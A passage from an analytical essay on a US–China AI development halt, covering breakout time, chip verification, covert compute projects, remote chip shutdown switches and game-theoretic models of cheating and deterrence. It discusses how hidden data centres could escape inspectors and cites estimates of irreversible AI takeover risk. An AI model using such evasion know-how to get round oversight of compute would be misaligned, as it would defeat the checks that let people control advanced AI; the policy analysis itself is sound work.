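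These shares matter more if the declared projects stop advancing. A LessWrong commenter suggested destroying the chip factories and many existing chips, so that if the deal collapsed, it would take 10 to 20 years for the race to resume. One of the planners thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but imagined a covert project with 100,000 chips improving its algorithms ten- or a hundredfold over a decade. That project would still be far behind the declared projects under Plan A, but it could be ahead of everyone in a world without new chips. The commenter replied that AI chips mostly fail after about five years, so the project would also need a secret supply of new ones.

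## How much of the breakout time would be usable warning?

A shorter breakout time matters because the other government has to notice a defection, decide what to do and do it before the time runs out. *Agreements Have a Clock* states this as a condition:

detection delay + response delay < breakout time

Detection delay runs from the start of the defection until the other government accepts that the defection is happening. Response delay runs from then until that government's response takes effect. If it responds by resuming its own training, this delay includes the three to five weeks of preparation estimated earlier. Warning is the breakout time minus the detection delay, and it is useful only if it is longer than the response delay.

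A fixed detection deadline can't meet this condition for long. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a requirement to find any defection within a year suits the first day of a halt, when the baseline follower needs twelve months to catch up. A year later the follower needs only 8.61 months, so inspectors who took ten months would meet the deadline but be too late.

Inspectors have even less time to find a defection because the leader needs time to respond. The table shows how soon they must find it for the leader to restart training in time, assuming the leader takes two months to choose a response and one month to restart. The follower in the second row is probably closest to China's position.

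| Follower | Defects on the first day | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% of early progress from copying (baseline) | 9 months | 5.6 months | 2.7 months |
| 41% from copying | 4.6 months | 1.6 months | too late from the start |

In Gan's example, each extra month of delay in responding takes about four months off the time that both governments would willingly keep the halt.

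A fixed end date relaxes the condition late in the halt. If the halt would expire before the follower could catch up, the leader restarts on schedule and stays ahead even if it never detects the breakout. In a 24-month halt, this protects the leader starting around month 16.5, when the baseline follower would need seven and a half months to catch up and the halt has the same time left.

### What would reveal a defection?

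If a government leaves the agreement openly, by expelling inspectors, switching off their cameras or stopping data transfers, its rival knows within days. Nearly all of the breakout time is then warning, except any time the government spent preparing before it left. But the rival also loses sight of what happens next, as the IAEA has in Iran since June 2025.

Misuse of declared chips is harder to spot. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could begin simple checks immediately if both governments let them into the data centres, counting the chips and installing security cameras to make sure none left. These checks would show where the chips were, but not what they were computing.

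MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a way to check the computing itself. A data centre's operator commits in advance to a record of its work that it can't change later. Inspectors then repeat the computations for randomly chosen entries on several independent machines that they trust. The evidence can link each pass of data through a model to a particular chip and time, and distinguish training from inference. MIRI treats zero-knowledge proofs, which let an operator prove mathematically what it computed without revealing the details, as a fallback if that technology matures.

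Random sampling works well because a large violation leaves many traces. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* does the sum for newly made chips. If inspectors test a fraction p of the chips and n of them are compromised, the chance of testing at least one bad chip is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If inspectors test one chip in a thousand, they have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 bad chips, and a 95% chance if there are 3,000. Similarly, if a forbidden run produced 1,000 false entries a day in the records and inspectors repeated the computation behind one entry in a thousand, they would probably find a false one on the first day and almost certainly within a week. This assumes that repeating a computation always exposes a false entry and that the records cover every chip.

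Scott Alexander estimates in Astral Codex Ten that the monitoring technology for Plan A would take one to two years to get ready. This may be optimistic, because he has recommended grants to organisations developing it. A halt that began before then would have to rely on counting chips and watching entrances. The delay matters less early in a halt, when breakout time is longest. Inspectors would need the better system by the second year, when the baseline follower could catch up in under nine months.

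Dean and Larsen, who both helped to write Plan A, studied the related question of how reliable records would be if AI companies reported how much of their compute goes into developing stronger models. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), they conclude that the basic method of having companies log their own work is too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They think further auditing could hold the error to about 6%, despite those reasons to cheat.

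An error of 6% is small if the aim is to cut this research from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, as in their example, but a halt aims to cut it to zero. If the 6% is a share of all compute, it comes to about 370,000 of the 6.1 million H100-equivalents that the five leading American developers used at the end of 2025. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, 370,000 H100-equivalents could finish a run of 10^27 operations in about 40 days. But inspectors may find it easier to spot a large banned training run than to measure how much research a company does, so the 6% probably overstates the problem for a halt.

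Inspectors have no records to sample from hidden sites, so they would depend on satellite images, electricity use, customs and bank records, and whistleblowers. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that these methods suit AI chips better than data or algorithms because large-scale training takes a lot of physical equipment, usually in big data centres.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one method among several, since what companies publish is incomplete. Smaller sites are easier to miss. Epoch AI, which maps American data centres from public information, warns that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. A 100-megawatt site can run roughly 70,000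 H100s, if each uses about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of cooling. Epoch AI adds that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who uses it or how much they use it.

None of these studies estimates how many months it would take to find a hidden AI site. The nuclear record is discouraging, since Syria began building its reactor at al-Kibar in about 2001 and American intelligence identified it only in 2007. An AI data centre uses far more electricity than a reactor under construction, but it also looks much like any other data centre. Even a two-year search would be too slow for every follower in the table, so an agreement has to guard against hidden sites mainly by finding the chips at the start.

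### How far could a covert project get?

The AI Futures Project expects to find nearly all existing chips because most are in data centres too large to hide, and the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC would lead to most of the others. It calculates that even if China hid the 1.5% that this search missed and used it to train the most dangerous military AI possible, China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

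The planners give three figures for the size of such a project. Their scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the untraced 1.5% would be 3 million. In the branch of the scenario that follows a Chinese covert project, the project has about 500,000. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a third estimate, from the planners' supplement. If China started diverting chips a year before the deal and the United States enforced the deal competently, China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". The median was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone finds the project later.

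The planners expect a long delay because compute drives progress and a covert project would have very little of it. The AI Futures Project thinks that without a deal, superintelligence would arrive in 2030, about a year after the deal begins in the scenario. Suppose that this last year of work would have used 100 million chips, half of the world's stock, which is about the share that the planners expect to go into AI research. The table gives a rough estimate of how long a covert project would need to do the same work if it had no outside help and its stock of chips never grew. One column uses Gan's rule for how compute speeds up research, and the other uses the planners' best guess.

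| Hidden H100-equivalents | Ten times the compute is 3.2 times as fast (Gan) | Ten times the compute is 6 times as fast (planners) |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 14 years | 62 years |
| 1.5 million | 8 years | 26 years |
| 3 million | 6 years | 15 years |

Most of these times are longer than a decade, but under Gan's rule they are shorter than that for projects with 1.5 million chips or more. The times would also shrink if a single company could have done the year's work with a fraction of the 100 million chips. If it needed only a fifth of the chips, the longest time in the table would fall from 62 years to about 18, and the shortest from 6 to less than 3. So the claim of more than a decade seems reasonable for a project with 500,000 chips, but less secure for one with 3 million.

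The estimate also depends on when the deal starts. In *Additional research for Plan A*, Thomas Larsen replies to a commenter that covert projects are much more worrying if the deal begins after AI has automated coding. A project that starts later has less progress left to make and better tools for making it. Larsen adds that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain quite uncertain.

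Leaked algorithms are the main reason to doubt that a covert project would need more than ten years to do about one year of work. One reader of the scenario asked why it would take that long when Plan A publishes nearly every new method. The planners replied that they prefer progress through added chips, which a covert project can't copy. But they estimate that it could still use about 38% of the declared projects' progress.

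The reply is convincing for the kind of progress the planners expect, but weaker against a discovery that makes small numbers of chips far more useful. The commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* starts from a common estimate that matching a human brain takes about one petaFLOP (10^15 operations) a second. By that estimate, 1.5 million H100-equivalents could run between 1.5 and 6 million brains' worth of computation. Nobody has an algorithm close to that efficient, but a covert project could use one if somebody else published it, and could develop methods that the deal had banned.

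The planners expect detection to improve over time. They think that by 2040, lie detectors and tools for checking a data centre without exposing its secrets would make them very confident that no covert project existed. Without those tools they are less sure, but they think inspectors would very probably find a project of 500,000 chips. They still estimate a 20% chance that a covert project will threaten the deal within ten years.

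These estimates are for a project seeking a decisive advantage while declared projects keep advancing until 2035. In a complete halt, a follower's covert project might pass the leader's frozen level much sooner. If Gan's equations are rerun with no growth in the baseline follower's chips, the follower still catches up in about 15 months, even though its own research is as slow as if it had 1.7% of the leader's compute. Gan may well overstate how much a follower can copy. Even so, a government concerned about the frozen level should not be reassured by an estimate of more than a decade, because that estimate is the time needed to gain a decisive advantage.

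### Checking chips or locking them

The response delay depends partly on what the agreement requires AI chips to do. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* compares two designs that add a secure processor to each chip. In a verification-based agreement, the processor lets a country prove what its chips have done. In a ruleset-based agreement, the processor blocks forbidden work, such as a training run above an agreed limit, and accepts new rules only if all or most member states have signed them.

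The paper warns that a verification-based agreement could collapse suddenly and start a very fast race, because no chips would be locked. But if reports arrive almost in real time, the other side could respond immediately, so the defector's head start would be short.

A ruleset makes sudden departure much harder. A country that left openly would have to start making chips without the locks, which would be slow enough for others to react. The danger is a secret flaw that unlocks very large numbers of one country's chips while its rival's stay locked. If new rules needed every member's signature, the cheating government could also refuse to sign any that would unlock its rival's chips.

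For example, suppose that inspectors take three months to discover a defection. Under a verification-based agreement, a rival that needs another month to restart would respond after four months. Under a ruleset, the rival might first need six months to unlock its chips, so it would respond after ten. A year into a halt, the baseline follower catches up in 8.61 months, so only the four-month response would come in time. The six months are a guess, since nobody has built such a system at scale.

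The paper supports its preference for verification with a simple model of two rivals. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. Defecting first is worth:

value of winning the race × chance of avoiding a catastrophe × chance that the first defector wins

If a government values winning at 1.5 and the race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, defecting is worthwhile only if the first defector has more than a 74% chance of winning. Fast detection would keep that chance near 50%, and a long head start could push it above 74%. If the government values winning at 2, the threshold falls to 56%, so even a short head start might be enough.

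The model treats losing the race as no better than a catastrophe. The paper acknowledges that a government would probably rather be conquered than destroyed, which makes racing more tempting than the model suggests. The paper also doesn't estimate how much a head start of a given number of months changes the chance of winning. The model therefore supports the claim that a longer head start makes an agreement less stable, but it doesn't show how much difference the choice of design makes.

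The paper describes one case where locks would be better, in which a country could gain a decisive advantage or cause a disaster within hours of breaking the rules, so even a quick response would come too late. In April 2025 the paper described this case as not very plausible. That judgement depends on what frontier models can do in a day, so it would need revisiting before any halt.

Plan A combines monitoring with a remote switch. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the chips in declared data centres would eventually carry software that lets either China or the United States stop them at any time. For those chips, the technical part of the response could take minutes, though someone would still have to decide to use the switch. The switch would not stop a hidden project that used older chips without the software.

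### From evidence to a decision

Governments have sometimes taken years to act on evidence of cheating. Gan cites a 1989 American assessment of START, the treaty that limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. The assessment distinguished between collecting information, judging whether a violation mattered strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time.

In 1983 American satellites found the Soviet Union building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. Moscow insisted the radar was for tracking objects in space, and admitted the violation only in 1989. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. It had already suspected the programme for some years, and it did not leave the treaty until 2019.

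The delay was shorter with North Korea. In 1992 IAEA samples suggested that the country had produced more plutonium than it had declared. The agency's board referred the case to the UN Security Council in April 1993, and North Korea and the United States reached a deal in October 1994. Even the delay of about nine months before the referral would give a baseline follower that defected a year into a halt enough time to catch up.

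Governments can move faster than they did in these cases. A radar or a new missile changes the military balance slowly, so Washington had time to argue. In October 1962, President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba six days after he saw photographs of Soviet missile sites there. The photographs were clear and the danger was close. A covert AI project might be just as dangerous, but the evidence would rarely be as clear.

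*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a range of suspicious behaviour, from refusing a single inspection to running an unverified model. A government might say that a shipment of chips was lost, for example, and its rival would have to decide whether that was true. If the chips needed a licence to run, refusing to license them would settle the matter. Discovering a secret data centre would raise a harder question, because nobody would know whether there were others. The accused government could offer more intrusive inspections to rebuild trust, but if it was still cheating, it would gain time while the inspectors worked.

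Gan's model assumes that every finding is true and public, and Gan acknowledges that false findings and private monitoring would need a richer model. A false alarm could end a working halt, so a careful government would wait for a second piece of evidence, much as the IAEA takes a second set of samples. Waiting gives a real cheat more time. Evidence from spies adds further delay, because a government may not be able to show it to allies or the public without exposing its source.

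Washington and Beijing don't yet have an agreed way to ask each other about such evidence. In September 2026 Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Beijing had not said whether it would accept. The system would be for accidents rather than accusations of cheating, but officials who already used it could at least ask on the same day why a camera had stopped working.

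## How long a breakout time would be enough to deter cheating?

Inspectors can't promise to detect cheating by a given date, so a government that is tempted to cheat has to judge how likely they are to detect it in time. A 1972 IAEA document gave nuclear inspectors the aim of deterring governments "by the risk of early detection". *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) quotes this phrase and covers inspection games, mathematical models in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether another player is obeying the rules, and that player decides whether to break them.

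*Timely inspection and deterrence*, a forerunner of Gan's work, studies games with a critical time, the longest a violation can go undetected before the agreement fails. *Agreements Have a Clock* sets this critical time to breakout time minus any response delay. Gan then calculates how long breakout time must be for both governments to prefer keeping the halt to cheating.

### What each outcome is worth

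In Gan's game, two countries have signed a halt, and each decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to pause or to advance in secret. Gan values survival at 1 and full control over advanced AI at another 4. The two countries share control equally unless one of them breaks out successfully and takes all of it. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. A catastrophe destroys everything of value, and it becomes more likely as more countries advance. The value of an outcome to a country is then:

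(1 − chance of catastrophe) × value if it survives − cost

| Outcome for one country | Chance of catastrophe | Value if it survives | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaks out while the rival waits | 20% | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 40% | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival breaks out | 20% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without inspectors, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. If the rival pauses, cheating is worth 3.2 and complying 2.5. If the rival cheats, cheating is worth 1.0 and complying 0.6. So both cheat and get 1.0 each instead of 2.5.

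Inspectors lower the value of cheating. If they find the secret programme within the breakout time, the other country restarts its own development, and the cheating country gets a payoff of 1.0 from an open race instead of 3.2.

### Two limits on monitoring

A country that cheats gains 0.7 over complying if it escapes detection (3.2 instead of 2.5) and loses 1.5 if inspectors catch it (1.0 instead of 2.5). Cheating has no expected benefit once the chance of getting caught reaches 0.7 / (0.7 + 1.5), or about 32%.

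How thorough the inspections must be to reach 32% depends on the breakout time. Gan assumes that findings arrive at random, at a steady average rate. If inspectors take s months on average to find a secret programme, and they have w months before it succeeds, the chance that they find it in time is:

1 − e^(−w/s)

This equals 32% when w/s is 0.383. Inspectors can take an average of 31 months to detect cheating and still deter a follower with a breakout time of 12 months, but only 16 months if the breakout time is 6 months.

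The other limit is how much governments will pay for monitoring. Gan assumes that monitoring costs each country 27/s, where s is the average search time in months, so halving the search time doubles the cost. A working halt is worth 1.5 more to each country than an open race, and neither will sign if monitoring costs more than that. The average search time therefore can't be shorter than 27/1.5, or 18 months.

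An agreement therefore needs a search time of at least 18 months that is still short enough to deter cheating. If the other country can respond immediately, this requires a breakout time of at least 0.383 × 18, or 6.89 months.

On the first day of a halt, the baseline follower's breakout time is 12 months, well above this threshold. Just enough monitoring to deter it from cheating lowers a complying country's payoff by 0.86, more than half of the gain from cooperating. The breakout time falls as both countries add chips, so this loss grows. After 18 months it is 1.46, which leaves a complying country with 1.04, barely more than the 1.0 it would get from a race. The breakout time reaches 6.89 months in month 18.9 of the planned 36, and from then on neither government would willingly accept enough monitoring to deter cheating.

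### What moves the threshold

The required breakout time is proportional to the price of monitoring, and each month of delay in responding adds a month to the required time. The table shows how long both governments would willingly keep the halt.

| Price of monitoring | Immediate response | One month's delay | Two months' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | month 31.8 | month 30.6 | month 25.4 |
| Baseline | month 18.9 | month 14.8 | month 10.9 |
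| Double | never | never | never |

The game stops applying at month 31.8, because from then on the halt would end on schedule before a new breakout could succeed. If the price doubled, the required breakout time would be 13.8 months, which is longer than the baseline follower's breakout time on the first day. A price increase of about three-quarters would be enough to prevent an agreement.

With the three months' delay assumed in the previous section, the required breakout time is 9.9 months, and cooperation ends at about month 7.

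Followers that copy less have shorter breakout times, so cooperation with them ends sooner. Each follower below starts six months behind the leader, and monitoring is at its baseline price.

| Follower | Breakout time on the first day | Both sides keep the halt until |
|---|---|---|
| 81% of early progress from copying (baseline) | 12.0 months | month 18.9 |
| 61% from copying | 9.1 months | month 8.0 |
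| 41% from copying | 7.6 months | month 2.5 |
| No copying, half the leader's compute | 6.0 months | never |
| No copying, the leader's compute | 4.4 months | never |

On Gan's payoffs, a halt with the 41% follower, the closest match to China, might last less than three months before one side preferred to race. Even a one-month response delay would stop it from starting. If monitoring cost half as much, this halt would last until about month 18 with an immediate response, or about month 4 with a three-month delay. A halt with the follower that has as much compute as the leader would also become possible, but it would last only about five months.

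When the two countries begin level, how long cooperation lasts depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a lead of six months of full-speed progress is enough, the halt never starts at the baseline price. If it takes twelve months, cooperation lasts until month 12.4, and if it takes eighteen, until month 22.8.

The United States could also cheat. Gan's main example gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond to a secret American programme, and the halt ends in month 18.9. If that time instead shrinks from 12 months as the United States adds chips, the halt ends in month 12.4.

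### When the follower expects to lose a race

Gan's baseline splits control equally in an open race, but a follower with a six-month lag and fewer chips might expect a smaller share, say 45%. A race is then worth 0.88 to it, and complying is worth 2.32, because Gan assumes that a halt preserves the same shares. A successful breakout is still worth 3.2. The follower therefore gains more from cheating successfully and less from the halt than in the baseline, so deterring it takes a higher chance of detection (38%).

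| Leader's share of control in a race | Breakout time the follower must have | Both sides keep the halt until |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 5.39 months | month 25.7 |
| 50% (baseline) | 6.89 months | month 18.9 |
| 55% | 8.94 months | month 10.8 |
| 60% | 11.15 months | month 2.9 |

These dates are for the baseline follower. A follower with a breakout time of 7.6 months would fail immediately if it expected only 45% of control.

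A large American lead therefore gives Washington more time to respond to a Chinese breakout, but it also makes cheating more attractive to China, which would expect less from either a race or a halt. Gan acknowledges that these effects could counteract each other but doesn't link them in the model.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which the size of the capability gap determines each country's chance of winning. A country that races and wins has a 15% risk of losing control of its AI, while a country that pauses has no such risk. Each country prefers to pause, provided the other does too, only if the harm from losing control is large enough compared with the benefit of winning safely. If the countries are level and the winner takes everything, the harm must be about 1.6 times the benefit. If the leader's advantage gives it a 73% chance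 of winning when both make the same choice, the required ratio falls to 0.4 for the leader and rises to 2.8 for the follower.

A larger capability gap thus makes the leader more comfortable with a pause but the follower harder to satisfy. Roussel and colleagues call the case in which the leader pauses and the follower races "subversion". Their game has no inspectors or breakout time, so it can't show whether the extra warning from a larger gap would outweigh the follower's extra temptation to cheat.

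### Why a one-in-three chance of detection is enough

Inspections that are just good enough to deter cheating would still let a follower that cheated succeed 68% of the time. They deter cheating because the follower would lose about twice as much by failing as it would gain by succeeding. Traffic fines can similarly deter speeding even though most drivers who speed on a given day don't get caught.

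The figure assumes that governments care only about average results. A lower chance of detection would be enough to deter a cautious government. The more serious problem is that the leader has to guess how the follower values each outcome. If the follower valued a successful breakout at more than about 3.9 instead of 3.2, no monitoring that both sides would pay for could deter it from cheating, even on the first day.

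A leader that didn't trust its own guess might want inspectors to catch most cheats. Cutting the chance of a successful breakout to 10% on the first day would require an average search time of about five months and cost 5.2, more than three times the whole gain from the halt. Even if both countries spent the entire gain on monitoring, they would have only a 49% chance of catching the baseline follower in time. So in this model, deterring the rival costs less than the halt is worth, but being sure of stopping it would cost more.

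Misuse of declared chips would probably be much easier to catch than this, but hidden sites are harder to find. If inspectors needed six years on average to find one, about as long as American intelligence took to find the Syrian reactor at al-Kibar, they would have a 15% chance of finding it within 12 months. In Gan's game, deterring the project would then require a breakout time of 28 months. One reactor is thin evidence for an average, but it suggests that a 32% chance could be hard to reach for hidden sites.

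### Would the leader really restart?

Detection deters cheating only if the other country would respond. In the baseline example, a leader that detects cheating restarts development, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and continuing to wait is worth 0.6. But if a race carries more than a 53% risk of catastrophe and the other values are unchanged, the leader does better to keep waiting, even though the rival wins.

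The risks in Gan's baseline game are milder than those in the scenario behind the rest of the model. The scenario uses a figure from the AI Futures Project, which supposed, "for the sake of example", that full-speed AI development would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Gan calculates that the risk would be 80% if a follower raced too. A race is then worth −0.2 on the baseline values, and the leader would rather let the follower win than race. The follower can cheat knowing this, so more inspectors wouldn't deter it.

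The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of halt, when both countries have done enough safety research to make a race more survivable. Until then, they would have to maintain the halt without a credible threat on either side. At the baseline price of monitoring, the agreement then works until month 10.4.

Lower risks cause a different problem, because avoiding a race is then worth less and governments would pay less for inspections. If full-speed development carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, a race between the two countries carries 28%. The leader would restart from the first day, but the agreement fails in month 0.1, or in month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

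A government that expected to deal with the same rival for decades might restart AI development even if doing so left it worse off, to show that its threats are real. Gan's model has only one round of decisions, so it omits this motive and may understate how well a threat to restart would deter cheating.

### Is cheating as tempting as Gan assumes?

Gan chose the payoffs without evidence of how governments value survival or control. The table below shows how the game's results depend on the value assigned to full control, with everything else kept at its baseline.

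| Value of full control (survival = 1) | Breakout time needed | Both sides keep the halt until |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | none, since cheating gains nothing | the end |
| 3 | 4.6 months | about month 30 |
| 4 (Gan) | 6.9 months | month 18.9 |
| 5 | 8.1 months | about month 14 |
| 8 | 8.9 months | about month 11 |

The result is most sensitive to the value placed on control when that value is low. If control is worth twice as much as survival instead of four times, an undetected breakout is worth exactly as much as the halt, and the prisoner's dilemma disappears.

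Several writers think that this is closer to the truth. The LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* compares the race to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together. Each will hunt the stag if sure that the other will, and otherwise settles for a rabbit. In the post's model, cheating on a rival that complies stops paying when the chance of catastrophe exceeds:

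benefit of winning / (benefit of winning + harm of catastrophe)

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of catastrophe is enough to deter cheating. If it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. In Gan's baseline, catastrophe is only about twice as bad as winning is good, so the chance would have to be 34%. Gan assumes that a lone cheat runs a 20% risk, which is too low to deter cheating.

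The disagreement is therefore mostly about how leaders weigh losing everything against winning. A government that regards extinction as many times worse than a rival's victory needs little deterrence, and would want inspections mainly to confirm that the other side agrees. But a commenter on the post points out that an ageing leader might see superintelligence as a chance to live almost indefinitely, which would make winning far more valuable to that leader than to the country. The post's reply is that government leaders don't yet think in those terms. That may be true now, but it offers little reassurance for an agreement meant to last for years.

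*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic, concluding that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work. In its model, countries race even when they expect to lose by it, because they expect to lose more by coming second, and a voluntary pause leaves those incentives unchanged. This is a good argument against a bare promise to stop, but a weaker one against Gan's agreement, in which inspections and a credible threat to restart cut the expected value of cheating from 3.2 to 2.5.

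Gan's game also leaves out attacks on the rival's programme. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China and finds that each would do best to sabotage the other, although both would grow faster if they cooperated. Adding the cumulative risk of catastrophe to the model could make cooperation possible. If sabotage were easy, a government might respond to a breakout without restarting its own training, and the 6.1-month wait for a credible threat would matter less. Sabotage could also start a war.

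### Trust, repetition and false alarms

Even when monitoring is good enough and cheap enough, mutual cheating remains a stable outcome in Gan's game. If each government expects the other to cheat, complying is worth less to it than the 1.0 it would get by racing, so both cheat. A breakout time of more than 6.89 months makes honest compliance possible but doesn't guarantee it.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) show how a country's decision to build superintelligence can depend on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose the US thinks its own superintelligence would have a 10% chance of escaping control, but that China has a 20% chance of building one first if the US holds back. If the US thinks a Chinese victory would be as disastrous as losing control, it builds. If it were confident that China wouldn't build, it would have no reason to take the 10% risk. Katzke and Futerman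 suggest that one country could commit to pausing on condition that the other does the same.

A real halt would also involve many decisions over many years. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) examine repeated choices in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. When players know how many rounds a prisoner's dilemma will last, the standard result is that they cheat in every round. Both cheat in the last round because no punishment can follow it, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. If nobody knows when the game will end, the threat of lasting retaliation can deter both from cheating.

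AI complicates this because whoever reaches a sufficiently powerful system ends the game. Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation is easier to sustain when such a system is unlikely to arrive in any one round and the countries are better off in the meantime holding back than racing. A halt that keeps models well below the dangerous level should make arrival in any one round unlikely. But arrival becomes more likely as chips accumulate, because a defector could then reach a dangerous system within a round or two. Abraham and colleagues also stress that retaliation works only if countries can detect cheating, so they still need monitoring even when the game is repeated.

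Inspectors in the games that Avenhaus and Krieger describe, unlike those in Gan's, can raise a false alarm, which harms both sides. If inspectors made false findings against an honest country at a tenth of the rate at which they would find a real cheat, then at the monitoring rate that suits the first day, the chance of at least one false finding in 36 months would be about 11%. The other country might restart because of it. If the two rates were equal, the chance would be 68%. Closer inspection could make this worse, because more searching also produces more suspicious results to explain.

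Monitoring also creates security risks. Gan counts only the money and staff it takes, and cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can also expose a country's weaknesses. Inspectors in a data centre might learn how to attack it or copy the methods used there. If governments counted these risks as part of the burden of monitoring, the required breakout time would rise in proportion. In Gan's example, it could rise by about three-quarters, but beyond that the halt could never begin.

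## What margin would Washington and Beijing each ask for?

Gan's threshold of 6.89 months applies to two imaginary governments, and Gan chose their values for winning, losing and surviving. A real government would set its own margin, meaning the shortest breakout time it would accept for its rival before signing. Neither Washington nor Beijing has named one, so what each would ask for has to be inferred from its position. Those positions conflict, because a capability gap that reassures the leader would alarm the follower.

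### What each side fears

A leader that halts risks being overtaken, so Washington would want China's catch-up time to be long, and a wider gap makes it longer. If Washington needed three months to respond to a finding, Gan's threshold would rise to 9.9 months. Under the simple catch-up formula, the follower closest to China's position would take that long to catch up only if the gap were a little over eight months, near the top of the range analysts measured in 2026.

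A wide gap also gives the leader less reason to sign. *Agreements Have a Clock* estimates an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. The chance falls to 29% if the leader pauses alone for twelve months, the longest it can wait before the baseline follower passes it. It falls to 27% if the follower pauses for those twelve months too, so China's signature on a one-year halt would lower the chance by two percentage points.

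The agreement is worthwhile only for a longer halt, which the leader could not risk alone. A joint halt of 24 months lowers the chance to 7% if the danger ends for both countries once either reaches the top of Gan's capability scale. If the other country's development stays dangerous after that, the chance is 79%, and the long halt achieves almost nothing.

Beijing has reason to fear both that the United States will advance in secret from a position that is already ahead and that it will wait until the halt ends and then restart legally. In Gan's 36-month halt, a leader that restarts on schedule reaches the end of the scale in three and a half months, and inspectors would have no violation to report. Beijing would therefore want either a narrower gap before the halt ends or a limit on how fast the leader may advance afterwards.

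### One gap cannot satisfy both

Suppose a lead becomes decisive at twelve months of full-speed progress. The table shows how long each country would need to gain that lead if it defected on the first day of a halt and the other did nothing. China is the follower that gets 41% of its early progress from copying. The American figure is twelve months minus the existing gap.

| Gap when the halt begins | China passes the frozen American level | United States builds a twelve-month lead |
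|---|---|---|
| None | at once | 12 months |
| 3 months | 4.4 months | 9 months |
| 6 months | 7.7 months | 6 months |
| 9 months | 10.5 months | 3 months |
| 12 months | 12.8 months | already has it |

If both governments wanted a year of breakout time, as in the Iran deal, Washington would need a capability gap of about eleven months and Beijing would need a gap of zero. The best compromise is a gap of about five months, which gives each side just under seven months of breakout time. That roughly equals Gan's threshold for an immediate response, so it leaves no time to prepare one. If chips kept doubling every six months, the same gap would give each side less than four months after a year of compliance.

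The result depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If six months were enough, the United States might already have a decisive lead, and Beijing would have no warning on the first day. If a decisive lead took eighteen months, an eight-month gap would give each side nearly ten months of warning, which is more comfortable but still less than a year.

Part of the conflict arises because the two columns measure warning time to different endpoints. Washington's warning ends when China pulls ahead by any amount, while Beijing's ends when the United States is a year ahead. Suppose Washington's warning also ended only when its rival had a twelve-month lead, and that China had a quarter of America's compute and copied nothing. China would need about 22 months to build that lead if it started six months behind, and about 19 if the countries started level.

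Closing the gap would therefore shorten Washington's warning by three months and lengthen Beijing's by six, since the American breakout time would rise from 6 months to 12. A deal on those terms looks possible, but American leaders would have to accept that China might be slightly ahead for a while, and the deal would work only as long as the United States keeps its advantage in chips.

### Why each side would ask for more

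These calculations assume the gap is known, but estimates in 2026 ranged from a few weeks to nine months. A government would plan for whichever end of that range is worse for its own security.

If both governments think the gap is six months but accept that it could be three or nine, Washington would plan for three and Beijing for nine. Washington could then count on only 4.4 months before China passes the frozen American level, instead of 7.7, and Beijing on only three months before the American lead reaches a year, instead of six. To be sure of a year's margin, Washington would want a measured gap of fourteen months rather than eleven. The best compromise falls from just under seven months each to about three and a half. Uncertainty of three months either way would therefore roughly halve the margin a deal could offer, even if the real gap were exactly six months.

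Each side also has reasons to suspect that the capability gap is less favorable to it than estimated. Beijing would worry about unreleased American models, and Washington about unreleased Chinese models and stolen weights. Washington would also be unsure how quickly China could catch up. Estimates for a follower six months behind range from 4.4 to 12 months, and a cautious planner would use the lower number.

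Each delegation would have an incentive to describe the capability gap in a way that supports a larger allowance. The Americans would gain by stressing how close China is, and the Chinese by stressing how far behind their country is. Iran's breakout time was easier to settle because inspectors could weigh its uranium and count its centrifuges.

### Margins that analysts have proposed

In the Iran deal, the United States wanted a year's warning of an Iranian bomb. In return it offered relief from sanctions, but no matching guarantee about its own arsenal. A halt between two AI powers can't easily copy that arrangement.

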